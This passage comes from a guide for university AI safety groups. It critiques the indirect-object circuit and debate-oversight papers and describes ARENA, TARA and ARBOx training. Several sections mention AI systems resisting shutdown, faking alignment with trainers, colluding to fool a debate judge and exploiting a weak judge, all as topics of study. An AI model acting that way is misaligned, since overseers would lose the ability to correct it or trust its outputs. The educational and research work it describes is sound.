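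Zhang and colleagues scored the circuit separately on sentences the model got right and sentences it got wrong. Using averages for the knockout, they found that the 26-head circuit matched 99.5% of the model's correct choices but only 15.2% of its mistakes. It gave the right answer on the rest of the sentences GPT-2 small got wrong. Its overall score, calculated with a baseline like the one in the recovered fraction, was still 0.956. Resampling instead of using averages lowered that score to 0.644 but raised the share of mistakes the circuit matched to 40.6%.

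To find what was missing, the researchers added 63 combinations of head and token position to the circuit. This raised the share of matched mistakes from 14.2% to 75.1% on new sentences, while agreement on correct answers fell by only 0.41 percentage points. Comparable random additions reached a median of 29.3%, so adding more heads was not enough by itself. Part of the explanation was the object in the sentence, which the simple rule ignores. When the researchers replaced information about that object with information about the word "snack", the circuit returned to the right name in 107 of the 137 newly matched mistakes.

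This does not overturn the original work, because many of the recovered mistakes passed through the same suppressing heads and Name Movers that Wang and colleagues found. The general mechanism has held up better than the claim that 87% measures how much of it they explained.

### Finding the same circuit twice

Wang and colleagues found their circuit by hand, but newer studies often use automated methods, which raises the question of whether a method finds the same circuit each time. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, tested this on GPT-2 small and two larger models by repeatedly resampling the input sentences and running the search again. They compared the circuits with the Jaccard index:

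J = connections in both circuits / connections in at least one circuit

For example, two circuits with 20 connections each, 14 of them shared, have an index of 14/26, or 0.54. The study's average across three models and three tasks was 0.561. The researchers tentatively suggest 0.8 as the minimum for calling a circuit stable. They mainly tested one family of automated methods, so the result does not show that the hand-built circuit is unstable.

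Other researchers are less worried. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) presents a search method that is much less sensitive to resampling, and argues that very poor scores on single sentences often result from how the score is defined. According to *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026), circuits vary with the researcher's choices but are still more stable than random circuits of the same size. Students new to the field would struggle to decide how much weight to give each argument.

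### What a group can settle by reading

For *Interpretability in the Wild*, the questions divide roughly like this:

| Question | What a group needs |
|---|---|
| How can 99.3% and 49% both be true? | Careful reading |
| How does the reported 87% differ from a recovered fraction? | Careful reading and some algebra |
| Why use three-name sentences for the averages? | Careful reading and a working knowledge of transformers |
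| Does the score survive a different knockout? | Code |
| Does the circuit make the model's mistakes? | Code, and the idea of checking mistakes separately |
| Which later criticisms matter most? | Someone who follows the field |

A group without an expert can partly make up for it by watching a recorded walkthrough of the paper. In *A Walkthrough of Interpretability in the Wild*, the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda goes through the paper on video with three of its authors. Members cannot interrupt a recording, but they can write down their questions beforehand and see which ones the video covers.

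AI assistants are useful, but their answers need checking. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) includes an answer in which GPT-5 correctly describes the circuit's main groups of heads but wrongly credits the original circuit paper to Anthropic. That paper is famous enough that a model can probably describe the circuit from memory, so a correct summary doesn't show that the assistant analysed anything, or that the student who asked for it could do the analysis.

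### A debate with a weaker judge

Readers of the second paper need less knowledge of transformers but more scepticism about what its experiment represents. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) examines how well a weaker AI model can supervise a stronger one. It tests four games, including debate.

Debate rests on the hope that even a weak judge can notice when one debater exposes a flaw in the other's argument. *The Oversight Game* (2025) summarises a theoretical result behind this hope, which is that debate with optimal play lets a judge with limited time answer any question in PSPACE, a class of problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory but perhaps an enormous amount of time. A group needs some complexity theory to understand the proof, but members can see its main limitation without any, because it assumes optimal play and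 real language models do not debate perfectly.

Engels and colleagues used 20 questions from each of four datasets. Each debater argued for its assigned answer over three rounds and could read everything said so far. The judge then read the transcript and picked a winner. The judge won if it chose the correct answer. Some questions were about a longer text that the judge could not see.

### From Elo ratings to 51.7%

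The researchers measured skill with Elo ratings, which come from chess. A player's rating goes up with wins and down with losses, and the gap between two ratings predicts who will win:

P(judge wins) = 1 / (1 + 10^((D − J) / 400))

Here J is the judge's rating and D is the debaters' rating. If the ratings are equal, the judge has a 50% chance. If the debaters are 400 points ahead, the chance is 1 / (1 + 10), or about 9.1%.

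Engels and colleagues report that the judge's success rate in debate is 51.7% at a 400-point gap. This shouldn't be compared with the Elo formula's prediction, which is just over a sixth as large, because the two numbers are based on different ratings.

The 400-point gap is in general ability, as rated on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from different models. The win formula uses separate ratings for judging and debating. The researchers fitted these to the results of the games, then drew a line relating each rating to general ability. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, stronger models were better at judging but no better at defeating the judge as debaters. A large gap in general ability can therefore become a small gap in the debate ratings, or even favour the judge. If a judge were 100 points ahead on the debate scale (an invented figure),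 the formula would give it a 64% chance of winning, however much stronger the debaters were in general ability.

The 51.7% also describes a chain of supervision. A trusted model supervises a slightly stronger one, which then supervises a stronger one still, until the chain reaches the target. Every step has to succeed, so the chances multiply:

P(success) = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

Whether 51.7% is a good success rate depends on the number of steps. With one step, the judge barely beats a coin toss. With two equally difficult steps, the judge has to win each about 72% of the time to reach 51.7%, while coin tosses would win both only 25% of the time. The paper plots the best number of steps beside the success rate, and a group should read the two together.

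Finally, no two models in the experiment were 400 points apart. Their general ratings ran from 1103 to 1377, a range of 274 points. The researchers extended their fitted lines beyond that range and assumed the lines would not flatten out. They ran only single debates and calculated the results of the chains. So the 51.7% success rate for a chain of models is a projection based on several assumptions.

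Careful reading and school algebra are enough to find all of this. Readers also need some statistics to judge whether a straight line is a sensible model, and some knowledge of how people use Chatbot Arena to judge whether its ratings measure general ability.

### What the debate game leaves out

The paper's weakest inference about debate may be that better judging means better supervision. A stronger judge might do well on TruthfulQA because it already knows the answers and barely needs the debate. The judge never answers alone in the game, so the results don't show how much the debate helped. Results on QuALITY are more convincing because its questions are about long texts that the judge could not read. Judges with greater general ability did better there too, but mostly not on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions.

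Twenty questions is also a small sample. If one judge hears one debate on each question and gets half of them right, the 95% margin of error is about 22 percentage points. Combining many pairs of models makes the fitted lines steadier, but every pair uses the same 20 questions, so an unusual set of questions would affect the results for all of them.

Real supervision is harder in other ways. Every question in the game has a known answer, while a supervisor may have to judge a long piece of research that nobody has checked. The researchers told the models to argue for a side, and a model that had learned to deceive might behave differently. They acknowledge that two advanced debaters could cooperate to fool the judge, and that the steps in a real chain may not be independent, so if the first supervisor misses a flaw, the next may inherit it.

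Nothing happens to the debaters after the verdict in the game, but developers would often use verdicts to train the model, which could then learn to exploit the judge's weaknesses. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) comes closer to this kind of training because it uses debate to decide which answers earn a reward. A group could read it next and discuss whether rewarding answers this way makes a weak judge more useful or gives the stronger model more to exploit.

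Members could answer some of these questions by running code. For example, they could have each judge answer the same dataset questions without a debate, then subtract that score from the judge's score with a debate. This would test the paper's weakest inference and require only 20 extra questions per judge and dataset.

### The two fields as group material

Interpretability is the easier field for a group that wants to run experiments. GPT-2 small has 124 million parameters, and anyone can download its weights. Patching each of its 144 heads on 100 sentences takes 14,400 short runs, which a laptop can handle. The answer to an IOI sentence is a single word, so scoring is automatic. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) uses five more copies of GPT-2 small that differ only in the random numbers used in training. As a follow-up project, students could check whether a circuit appears in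 all of them.

A group that studies a small model for convenience may become very good at explaining a model far simpler than the ones people worry about. Méloux and colleagues found that circuits were less stable in the larger models they tested, and Wang and colleagues saw signs of more complicated behaviour in GPT-2 medium, the next size up from GPT-2 small.

Oversight experiments need at least a judge, debaters and questions with known answers. By a rough count, the debate game used 13 models. If every judge read the same transcripts, one dataset would take 1,560 speeches and 3,380 verdicts. A student version with three models would need only 360 speeches and 180 verdicts, so cost is not always the obstacle. A bigger problem is that commercial models change or disappear. Engels and colleagues left one model out of the debates because the service they used no longer offered it, and they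 warn that providers may have updated others during the study. Students can still run Wang's experiment on the same model.

The assumptions in oversight research are also harder to check. *Confirmation bias* (2025) lists several alternatives to debate that differ in how the models interact and what each can see, so choosing debate means assuming a particular form of supervision. Researchers often compare debate with consultancy, in which a single model argues for one answer and the judge asks it questions. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) summarises experiments in which both human and AI judges were less accurate with consultancy than with debate. But those experiments made the consultant argue for the wrong answer half the time. Consultancy would look better if real models are usually right, and nobody knows how often future systems will be.

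The choice of judge can reverse a result. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), two models work through their disagreement together instead of debating. With the weakest judge, this method beat debate by an average of 6.3%, but with two stronger judges it did worse by 3.7% and 2.8%. The comparison covers one pair of models, because the researchers excluded a second pair that showed no significant variation in judge ability. A group that read only the headline result could conclude that cooperation is generally better than debate.

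Interpretability also has contestable assumptions, as the arguments over knockouts show, but students can usually change the knockout and rerun the experiment the same evening. They can vary the judge or the questions in a debate too, but no experiment on today's models can show how closely the debate resembles the supervision of a much more capable system. An oversight paper is therefore better material for an argument, provided that someone has checked the numbers first.

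## Technical tracks that require machine learning

Students need to know how to program and roughly how a neural network learns before they can rerun an interpretability experiment. Technical tracks teach the rest through coding exercises, but even fourteen weeks is too short for students with no background. Organisers therefore have to decide what applicants should already know and how to check it.

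### Who gets in

Some groups list the concepts applicants should know and let them judge their own readiness. AISST expects applicants to its *Introductory Technical AI Safety Fellowship* to be familiar with deep neural networks, stochastic gradient descent and reinforcement learning. Over a hundred people applied in past semesters, and about half got in. In spring 2025, CAIAC's *Technical Fellowship* at Columbia used the same list and recommended introductory materials to read before the first meeting. Despite their names, both courses are discussion groups. The requirement is not always strict. For one round, announced in *Summer AI Safety Intro Fellowships in Boston and Online* (2025), AISST only "especially encouraged" people with machine-learning experience to apply.

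A concrete list of prerequisites can help applicants judge more accurately whether they are ready. Sydney AI Safety, which is not a student group, discourages applications from people who don't understand vector spaces, gradient descent or the difference between training and test data. It may make an exception for someone who makes a convincing commitment to catch up before the track starts.

MIT AI Alignment asks technical questions only in its application for membership, which gives access to ARENA. The bootcamp it runs with the Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative, a local AI safety organisation, requires only Python and introductory linear algebra. The bootcamp is a full-time course in replicating papers, but it requires less machine learning than a two-hour weekly discussion at Harvard because it has days to teach how networks train.

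Georgia Tech's student group, AISI, asks applicants for a lot of information but doesn't say what it requires. The *AI Safety Fellowship Application* lists ten topics, from data structures and linear algebra to deep learning, and applicants tick the ones they have significant experience in. They also attach a résumé, write short essays, and say how much money they would hypothetically bet on attending four of the six weeks. Georgia Tech says more than 70 students take part each semester, so organisers probably value a form they can scan quickly.

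ARENA's London bootcamp is much more selective. It received 571 applications for its May and June 2026 cohort and, after a coding test and interviews, started with 27 people. The previous cohort's test was "Leetcode-style", with short programming puzzles like those in software job interviews. People who passed these tests were not necessarily experienced in machine learning. On arrival, the summer 2026 participants rated their own PyTorch skills at an average of 4.3 out of 10.

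| Filter | What it can detect | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| List of concepts (Harvard, Columbia) | Applicants who know they are unprepared | People who overrate or underrate themselves |
| List of topics studied (Georgia Tech) | Exposure to mathematics and programming | How much they remember, and whether they can apply it |
| Technical questions (MIT) | Whether they can answer a particular problem | Persistence, and help from an AI assistant if nobody supervises |
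| Coding puzzles (ARENA) | Fluency in programming | Knowledge of machine learning, and judgement about experiments |
| Completed fellowship (Harvard and MIT membership) | Attendance, and familiarity with the arguments | Any ability to code |

It is hard to tell from any of these filters whether an applicant will still be attending in week ten. Georgia Tech does ask about this with its imaginary bet, but applicants lose nothing by naming a large sum.

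### What ARENA teaches in 2026

ARENA's public course has five chapters, numbered from 0. Chapter 0 covers the fundamentals: PyTorch, training, and networks for recognising images. In London it fills an optional first week, which 25 of the 27 people who started in May 2026 attended.

Chapter 1 covers transformers and interpretability. Students build a transformer from scratch, then learn TransformerLens, a library for reading and changing a model's internal numbers. After that they can choose from many exercises. Classmethod's *I tried out "ARENA," a free curriculum for learning AI safety* (2026) lists exercises on the indirect object circuit, on a small model that checks whether brackets balance, and on OthelloGPT, a transformer trained on moves from the board game Othello.

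ARENA's founder, Callum McDougall, added three topics to this chapter in early 2026, which he describes in *New ARENA material*. The simplest is the linear probe, a small classifier that reads a model's activations, the numbers its layers compute:

P(statement is true) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

Here h is the list of activations, and training sets the weights w and the constant b. Students replicate a study that found that a language model's activations for true and false statements separate cleanly, then one that uses probes to look for deception. A probe can find information that the model never uses, so students still need an intervention, such as patching, to show that the model uses it.

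The second new topic is activation oracles, language models trained to answer plain-language questions about another model's activations. The third is attribution graphs, which map how a model reached one particular answer. The nodes are features, patterns in the activations that often have a recognisable meaning. A connection estimates how much one feature contributed to another:

contribution of s to t ≈ (activation of s) × (∂t/∂s)

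Even a very active feature contributes nothing if changing it would not change t. Students first write their own code to calculate these contributions and prune the weak ones, then use a published library that does the same work.

Chapter 2 teaches reinforcement learning. Students write one program that estimates the future reward of each action and another that adjusts the probabilities of actions directly. They then move on to RLHF. Since 2026, the chapter has also covered training on verifiable rewards, where a program rather than a person checks the answer.

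In Chapter 3, students build evaluations. They decide what danger to test for, generate questions with a language model, and run the tests with Inspect, a library from the UK's AI Security Institute. The 2026 version adds AI control. Participants that summer found this chapter less polished than the earlier ones and had more trouble telling whether their work was on track. Some wanted more guidance on baselines and statistical significance.

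Chapter 4, on alignment science, is entirely new. It has five sets of exercises:

- **Emergent misalignment** uses small models whose training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour made them behave badly in general.
- **Science of misalignment** examines models that resisted being shut down or pretended to share their trainers' aims. Students test whether there is a more innocent explanation, such as plain incompetence.
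- **Interpreting reasoning models** has students resample parts of a model's written reasoning to see which steps change the answer.
- **Persona vectors** looks for directions in the activations that correspond to a model's character, then pushes the model along them.
- **Investigator agents** has students build an AI system that questions another model over many turns to bring out bad behaviour.

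McDougall estimates that each new set takes one or two days. A track that covers one ARENA day per week would need eight to sixteen weeks for the three new interpretability topics and Chapter 4 alone, so student groups have to choose which sets to cover. Choosing is fairly easy because anyone who has built the transformer can start most of the sets in any order.

Scalable oversight was among the additions that ARENA participants requested most often in summer 2026, and some requested debate. A group that relies on ARENA will therefore be much better prepared for a paper like *Interpretability in the Wild* than for one on weak judges evaluating strong debaters.

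### Turning a paper into exercises

ARENA's exercise writers usually begin with working code. For the indirect object circuit, they started from TransformerLens' *Exploratory Analysis Demo*, a notebook that retraces the analysis by Wang and colleagues. They replicate the main results, split the code into functions that each need one new idea, and write hints for the places where they got stuck.

Induction heads, the subject of *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022), make a good example because their behaviour is simple. If a text mentions "Captain Ruiz" and later says "Captain" again, an induction head attends to "Ruiz" and makes it more likely to come next. This takes two heads in different layers. The earlier one records, at "Ruiz", that the previous token was "Captain". The induction head then matches the second "Captain" to that record.

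Tsugrii (2025), in *Induction Heads*, has readers find the heads, look at their attention patterns, switch them off and measure the effect. A technical track could turn this into five tasks, each with a check:

1. **Make the text.** Choose 50 random tokens and repeat them in the same order. Token 51 should match token 1, token 52 should match token 2, and so on.
2. **Measure the loss.** The loss on each token is −ln P(correct token). GPT-2 small has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so blind guessing gives ln 50,257, or about 10.8. The average loss should be at least about that high in the first copy and much lower in the second.
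3. **Score every head.** Calculate how much attention each token in the second copy pays to the token that followed its earlier appearance. Test the function on invented attention patterns before using it on the model.
4. **Switch off the highest-scoring head.** The loss on the second copy should rise more than it does after switching off other heads in the same layer.
5. **Find its partner.** Switch off a head in an earlier layer that attends to the previous token. If the two work together, the induction head's score should fall.

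The score in the third task is an average over every position t in the second copy:

induction score = average of A(t, t − n + 1)

A(t, s) is the share of position t's attention that goes to position s, and n is the length of the random sequence, here 50. A perfect induction head scores 1, while a head that spreads its attention evenly scores about 0.014.

It is easy to write t − n instead of t − n + 1. The program still runs and produces a convincing chart, but it picks out heads that attend to the earlier copy of the same token, which is a different behaviour. Testing the code on an invented pattern whose correct score is 1 exposes the mistake immediately. Without this test, a pair of beginners could spend the afternoon interpreting the wrong heads.

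The last two tasks matter because an attention pattern alone doesn't show what a head does. *ARENA week 4 • Intro to Mech Interp*, an unofficial companion to the course, treats patterns as clues, then has students measure each head's contribution and study its weights. Groups can also study the mechanism without a computer, using exercises in the Transformer Circuits Thread, an online series by interpretability researchers. Readers write out the weights of attention heads by hand, including those of an induction head that copies text.

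All this takes longer than the finished code suggests. In *Find the induction heads in GPT-2* (2023), one learner reports spending about eight hours on a similar exercise, mostly on ARENA's material.

A student who passes every check still has a simplified picture of induction heads. Saanum (2025) found that some induction heads also use the tokens before the repeated one, and attend to the continuations that are likely. The random text above cannot reveal this, because most tokens in it have only one earlier copy, so there is only one continuation to attend to. Students also get little practice in designing experiments, because the exercise writer has already chosen the experiment.

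McDougall tries to correct for this with an exercise in which students work out why an attempt to steer a model failed. ARENA used to recommend writing the code without AI assistants, but he now leans towards letting more people use them to move faster, and having students complete only the exercises that seem worthwhile. This saves time, but a notebook full of passed tests no longer shows that its owner could have written the code. Organisers could ask each pair to predict a result before running the experiment, because a prediction is harder to delegate without anyone noticing.

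### A week on a part-time course

The best-documented part-time version of ARENA is the Technical Alignment Research Accelerator (TARA), which ran in Sydney and Melbourne from 1 March to 31 May 2025. It is not a student group, and its participants included full-time software engineers as well as students. But like university groups, it had to teach a full-time course to people who are busy during the week.

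TARA met on Saturdays from 9:30 to 5:00 and covered roughly one ARENA day each time, starting with an hour-long lecture. ARENA's experience in London suggests that such lectures are easy to get wrong. About ten of the 26 participants who finished there in summer 2026 criticised the morning lectures, mostly for being rushed, while a similar number praised them. Some suggested reading the material first and using the lecture for questions.

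After the lecture, participants worked in pairs. In pair programming, one person types while the other watches for mistakes and thinks about the next step, and they swap regularly. Each has to explain their reasoning aloud, so misunderstandings surface early. It works much less well if one partner already knows the answer, because that person may do all the typing.

When a pair got stuck, they could ask Dan Wilhelm, TARA's only teaching assistant, who worked remotely. If all 21 participants came and lunch took an hour, he had about half an hour for each pair. If several pairs got stuck on the same difficult exercise at once, some would have had to wait.

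Participants studied alone for an average of 3 hours 25 minutes each week. Together with the 14 Saturdays, this came to about 140 hours, excluding any work at home on final projects. That is nearly four times as long as Columbia's Advanced Technical Fellowship.

Participants spent the last three weeks on projects, such as adding tests to a public collection of evaluations, investigating open questions about OthelloGPT and studying how language models plan. Everyone had to present their work to complete the programme. The organisers now think ready-made project proposals might improve the results, since choosing a question that fits into three weeks is itself a research skill.

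### Completion and cost in Australia

TARA received 46 applications and admitted 21 people, 19 of whom finished. Each participant paid a bond of 150 Australian dollars and got back 165 if they finished, which required attending at least 10 of the 14 Saturdays and completing a project.

A completion rate of 90% is high for a course that takes up every Saturday for three months. Fewer than half of those who enrolled in the 2022 Harvard and MIT introductory fellowship were still attending near the end of the term. But the bond may not be the reason, since anyone who applies for 14 full Saturdays is probably committed already, and TARA had no group without a bond for comparison. With only 21 people, the result is also compatible with a true dropout rate from about 1% to 30%.

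The programme cost 18,880 Australian dollars, or about 899 per person admitted and 994 per person who finished. The organisers estimate that one more participant would have added only 382, because most of the spending was fixed. Costs were this low because the venues were free and volunteers did work that the organisers expect to pay for in future. A university group may also have free rooms and volunteers, but student volunteers may have less time during exams.

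TARA also claims that its format keeps over 70% of the quality of more intensive programmes. This is a guess, because the organisers relied on surveys and did not test anyone's skills. All 19 finishers answered the final survey, but the two people who left did not, and they might have been the most critical.

Participants felt least able to explain the material from week 8, on OthelloGPT. The model receives only a list of moves, and researchers use probes to find out whether it represents the board. Readers need to understand transformers, probes and interventions to follow this work, so anyone who fell behind in weeks 4 to 7 probably couldn't follow it.

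The organisers left out reinforcement learning for lack of time, since ARENA's full five weeks would have taken 25 Saturdays. Several participants asked for the missing chapter. The gap is important because reinforcement learning is one of the three topics that Harvard and Columbia expect people to know before an introductory discussion course, and without it, students may struggle to understand RLHF or goal misgeneralization.

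### Uneven preparation and attrition

Differences in participants' backgrounds cause more problems in technical tracks than in reading groups because a technical track's material is cumulative. Someone who misses a paper in a reading group can still join the next discussion, while a technical track participant who never understood how a transformer works will struggle with nearly every exercise after the third week.

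TARA's organisers deliberately mixed experience levels. They changed the pairs every week and expected beginners and experts to learn from each other, but some participants did not fully engage with their partners, and some felt that the difference in skill held them back. These problems may eventually drive people away. One participant who finished the course was less motivated to work in AI safety afterwards, mainly because the course was difficult.

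Although ARENA accepted only about one applicant in twenty in 2026, it still reports large differences in what participants knew on arrival. Several participants found the interpretability week too fast, and some said that they and others got through only about half the material. A pair that falls behind in a full-time course can catch up in the evening or ask for help the next morning, but in a weekly course they may have forgotten the problem by the next session.

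Organisers have tried several remedies:

- **Preparation before the course.** TARA offered an optional week of prerequisites and an online meeting, but the organisers admit that it was rushed. The summer 2026 syllabus from MIT AI Alignment opens with a self-paced introduction to neural networks and transformers.
- **Groups by experience.** Harvard and Columbia say they may put people with similar backgrounds together. This is easier with fifty students than with twelve.
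- **Better pairing.** ARENA's participants fill in a two-minute form each day, and an algorithm uses their answers to match people who work well together. Opinions about pair programming still varied more than those about any other part of the 2026 summer course.
- **A financial commitment.** TARA's bond rewards attendance, but 150 dollars may put off students with little money, even if they expect to get it back.

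TARA's organisers are considering further changes, including coding tests, interviews, shared study sessions during the week, clearer time limits for exercises and cutting the least useful problems. A coding test would make the cohort's skills more even, but by turning away some of the people the course might help most. It also requires plenty of applicants, and TARA admitted almost half of its 46 applicants. A campus group with 20 applicants for 12 places would probably gain more from a well-run preparation week that ends in a short exercise every participant does alone, so that the organisers can see who is stuck before pairing people.

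## Weekend workshops and two-week bootcamps

Students on a technical track have to fit difficult material around their classes for months. Some groups also run events that take up a whole weekend or two weeks. Many of these events are called "workshops", although organisers have very different goals for them.

A **retreat** is a weekend of talks and conversation. Organisers hope students will get to know researchers, discuss current work and make firmer career plans. A **coding weekend** should end with a program that runs, such as a small transformer or part of a replicated paper. A **short bootcamp** gives participants two or three weeks of full-time practice, after which they should be able to write and debug a simple experiment themselves.

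A retreat can succeed without any coding, though a group whose members know the AI safety arguments but cannot code would get more from a coding weekend.

### The Harvard-MIT weekends

The Harvard and MIT groups hold joint weekend workshops every semester. For autumn 2024, AISST planned two weekends in the middle of term because the venue could not hold everyone at once, and each student could attend only one. The programme ran from Friday evening to Sunday afternoon, with talks, small-group discussions and research sprints (short bursts of work on a research question). Most of the students were members of the two groups or had recently finished one of their introductory fellowships. The autumn weekends were mainly technical, and the organisers expected to hold a policy workshop the following spring.

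Columbia's group attended the April 2025 workshop in Essex Woods, Massachusetts. CAIAC's *News* (2025) names six speakers. Two were professors, David Bau of Northeastern University and Brad Knox of the University of Texas at Austin. The others worked at OpenAI, Anthropic, Redwood Research and METR, an organisation that measures what AI models can do. The Anthropic speaker, Sam Marks, had organised the Harvard-MIT introductory fellowship in 2022. Columbia's members also met students from Boston University and Georgia Tech.

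MIT AI Alignment says participants at some past workshops built transformers from scratch or replicated papers. The group does not name the papers or say how much of each the students reproduced. The series has included both retreats and coding weekends, so applicants may want to ask for the programme before they sign up.

The 2022 organisers ran two retreats attended by 85 different people, including students, discussion leaders, research mentors and guests from AI companies and funders. *Update on Harvard AI Safety Team and MIT AI Alignment* calls these retreats "unusually impactful", even compared with other retreats. Its main evidence is that "multiple participants" at each one said they had become significantly more likely to pursue a career in alignment research or a related field. It does not give the number, and some of the 85 already had such careers. Many attendees also followed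 up about staying involved with the groups, which is better evidence because it required them to do something.

### One student's weekend in spring 2026

A Carnegie Mellon student who flew in for the spring 2026 workshop describes it in a blog post, *Are we cooked?* (2026). The other guests included undergraduates from universities with AI safety clubs, graduate students, people changing careers, and staff from AI companies, government and non-profits. Saturday had talks, group discussions and one-to-one meetings. The student spent almost every minute from 10 a.m. on Saturday until 5 a.m. on Sunday thinking or talking, and later fell ill.

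On Friday, Ross Nordby of Anthropic had the audience estimate the probability that AI would kill more than a billion people under different conditions, such as different kinds of regulation. The exercise is useful because people can check whether their estimates are consistent:

P(catastrophe) = P(strong rules) × P(catastrophe if rules are strong) + P(weak rules) × P(catastrophe if rules are weak)

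Suppose someone thinks strong rules have a 25% chance of passing and puts the risk at 2% with them and 10% without them. The overall risk should then be 0.25 × 2% + 0.75 × 10%, or 8%. If the same person had earlier put the overall risk at 3%, at least one of the numbers has to change. The calculation doesn't show which one, or whether any of them is realistic.

The student mostly records changes in opinions and plans. Before the workshop, the student distrusted AI companies, thought that talk of a race with China was exaggerated and did not expect the world to end within five years. Afterwards, the student took more seriously the possibility that AI would soon automate research, and was less sure that working at OpenAI was wrong. The student still wanted to go to graduate school but was now considering working in industry or at a non-profit first, partly because Bau advised starting a PhD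 only with something one needs to teach others.

The post does not describe any coding or replication, but the student wrote it to record how their views had changed and may have left out technical things they learned. It also covers only one person's experience, and that person is unusually reflective. The student felt alone for a few days afterwards and heard that other attendees had felt the same way. Groups could arrange a meeting the following week so that attendees can talk through what they heard once they have rested.

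### Do retreats mainly pass on opinions?

A sceptic could object that a weekend like this mainly teaches students what a particular community believes. Parts of the student's account support this. Many speakers stressed that AI far more capable than humans might arrive within two to six years, and that this left little time to prepare. Only one of Saturday's speakers was an academic, and the student met unexpected resistance to the idea of an academic career.

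The student also writes that the groups get most of their funding from organisations linked to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. One of these, the large grantmaker Open Philanthropy, also sent guests to the 2022 retreats. A student who has barely slept and is surrounded by people who have built careers on an idea may find it hard to tell whether an argument is strong or just popular.

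The 2022 organisers' measure of success has the same flaw. Participants could say they were now more likely to join the field because they had discovered a fascinating open problem or because they wanted to fit in.

The organisers held retreats because they believed that their guests had sped up several careers, and because newer students often told them that talking to professionals had been highly important in getting more involved. These are good reasons if the aim is to bring people into the field, but they do not answer the objection, because an event can recruit people by persuading them of something false.

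On the bus home, the student argued with other attendees about academia and about how soon powerful AI would arrive. The student still supported strong regulation, and was surprised to find that many researchers who expected powerful AI soon did too. Reading papers would probably not have corrected this misconception about researchers' views.

Retreats probably change opinions more than skills, but this is a serious fault only if students hear one side. In 2022, the Harvard and MIT organisers held a debate about the risks and benefits of research on RLHF, then began a document in which both sides jointly explained their disagreement. A retreat could do the same with a well-informed critic from outside the community. Organisers could also copy the student who wrote down their views on the flight to Boston. If all participants did this privately, then a month later answered the same questions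 and gave the best argument against their new view, the organisers would learn much more than from a survey on Sunday afternoon.

### Coding weekends and hackathons

A weekend is long enough for one substantial exercise if someone has prepared it well. ARENA's participants build GPT-2 in a day, and one said in the programme's impact report that it felt like learning "months of work in just a few hours" (ARENA (2026)). But they had passed a coding test to get in and had help from experienced teaching assistants. They also do not always finish. In *A Proposal for a Better ARENA*, a former participant and teaching assistant explains that many of the exercise notebooks deliberately contain more than a day's work, and that ARENA recommends skipping exercises or looking at solutions when time is short.

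The indirect object circuit would suit a coding weekend because the model is small and its answers are easy to score. Organisers could plan it like this:

- **Friday evening:** Students read the method and get GPT-2 small running on their laptops. Anyone with a software problem gets help before the main work starts.
- **Saturday:** Pairs measure the logit difference, compare it with the published 3.56, then patch each of the 144 heads.
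- **Sunday:** Each pair changes one part of the experiment, such as the knockout, and predicts the result before running it. They present what happened, including any failures.

Students would then have reproduced a result and taken a small step towards extending it, without having to choose a paper, find its data or decide which measurement matters.

In a hackathon, teams choose or receive a problem and try to produce a working project by a deadline, so they have to make more of these decisions. Members of MIT's group help run hackathons, but the group mentions no results, so students elsewhere can't see whether the teams produced anything other researchers could use. Publishing each team's code and a one-page summary would take little work, and failed experiments would be worth including.

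ARENA added a hackathon to its summer 2026 course. Participants liked having two chances to run a small research project, one in the hackathon and one in the final week. But they had already spent weeks on coding exercises, so their experience is weak evidence of how students would do straight after an introductory fellowship.

The proposal to change ARENA would go further and replace most of its exercises with four week-long research sprints. The argument is that exercises have known answers, while researchers have to work without knowing whether an experiment will succeed. One person who replied thought participants would first need to relearn some of the material and would lose hours to software problems. Organisers would therefore have to provide teaching assistants and very specific projects of about 20 to 30 hours with concrete goals.

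A weekend has only about half that time, so its projects should be even narrower. A team could find out by Sunday whether switching off a particular attention head has the same effect in a retrained copy of GPT-2 small, but not how language models deceive people.

### ARBOx in Oxford

ARBOx gives students more time to recover from mistakes. The Oxford group ran the first edition in January 2025, modelled on CaMLAB, a similar programme in Cambridge, England (OAISI, *Apply for ARBOx*, 2024), and had run four editions by July 2026. The bootcamp is free, and the organisers provide lunch and house participants who live outside Oxford. According to OAISI (2026), many more applicants meet the technical requirements than there are places.

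Students run ARBOx, but for the second edition OAISI looked mainly for postgraduates and working professionals, and said it would consider strong undergraduates. The first edition also welcomed people who planned to work on AI governance, because the organisers thought basic machine learning was useful in many AI safety jobs. They considered a separate stream for non-research careers in 2026 but dropped it.

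ARBOx fits its shortened ARENA syllabus into ten days of morning lectures and afternoon pair programming. A teaching assistant who worked there recalls the second edition's schedule in a reply to *A Proposal for a Better ARENA*:

| Days | Work |
|---|---|
| 1 | Convolutional networks, often used to recognise images |
| 2 | Transformers |
| 3 | Induction heads |
| 4 | The indirect object circuit |
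| 5 | Another interpretability topic |
| 6–7 | Reinforcement learning |
| 8–10 | A project |

Participants therefore reach the indirect object paper two days after they first work on transformers. At that stage they are mostly following a replication that someone else designed. They can do more on their own during the three-day project, for which the organisers in 2026 suggested replicating recent work such as emergent misalignment.

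James Lester, the Oxford group's president, has published some of the survey results. Participants gave an average score of 9.15 out of 10 when asked whether ARBOx had helped them develop technical skills in machine learning for AI safety. Of the 19 people in the second cohort who answered a question about the bootcamp's length, 14 were happy with two weeks, five wanted longer and nobody wanted less.

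Lester does not say which cohort gave the 9.15 average. It was probably not the same 19 people, because 19 whole-number scores cannot average 9.15 with ordinary rounding. More importantly, the score measures how strongly people agreed that the course had helped, so a beginner who learned a little and an expert who learned a lot could both answer 10. Lester warns that end-of-course surveys can be misleading, and the organisers were following up with participants six months later. The surveys also cannot separate the effect of good teaching from that of selecting strong applicants.

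Lester also thinks that much of ARBOx's value comes from confidence, motivation and a sense of direction, which a good retreat may offer in a weekend. If he is right, a group with little money might get some of the benefit much more cheaply, although its members would still need to learn to code.

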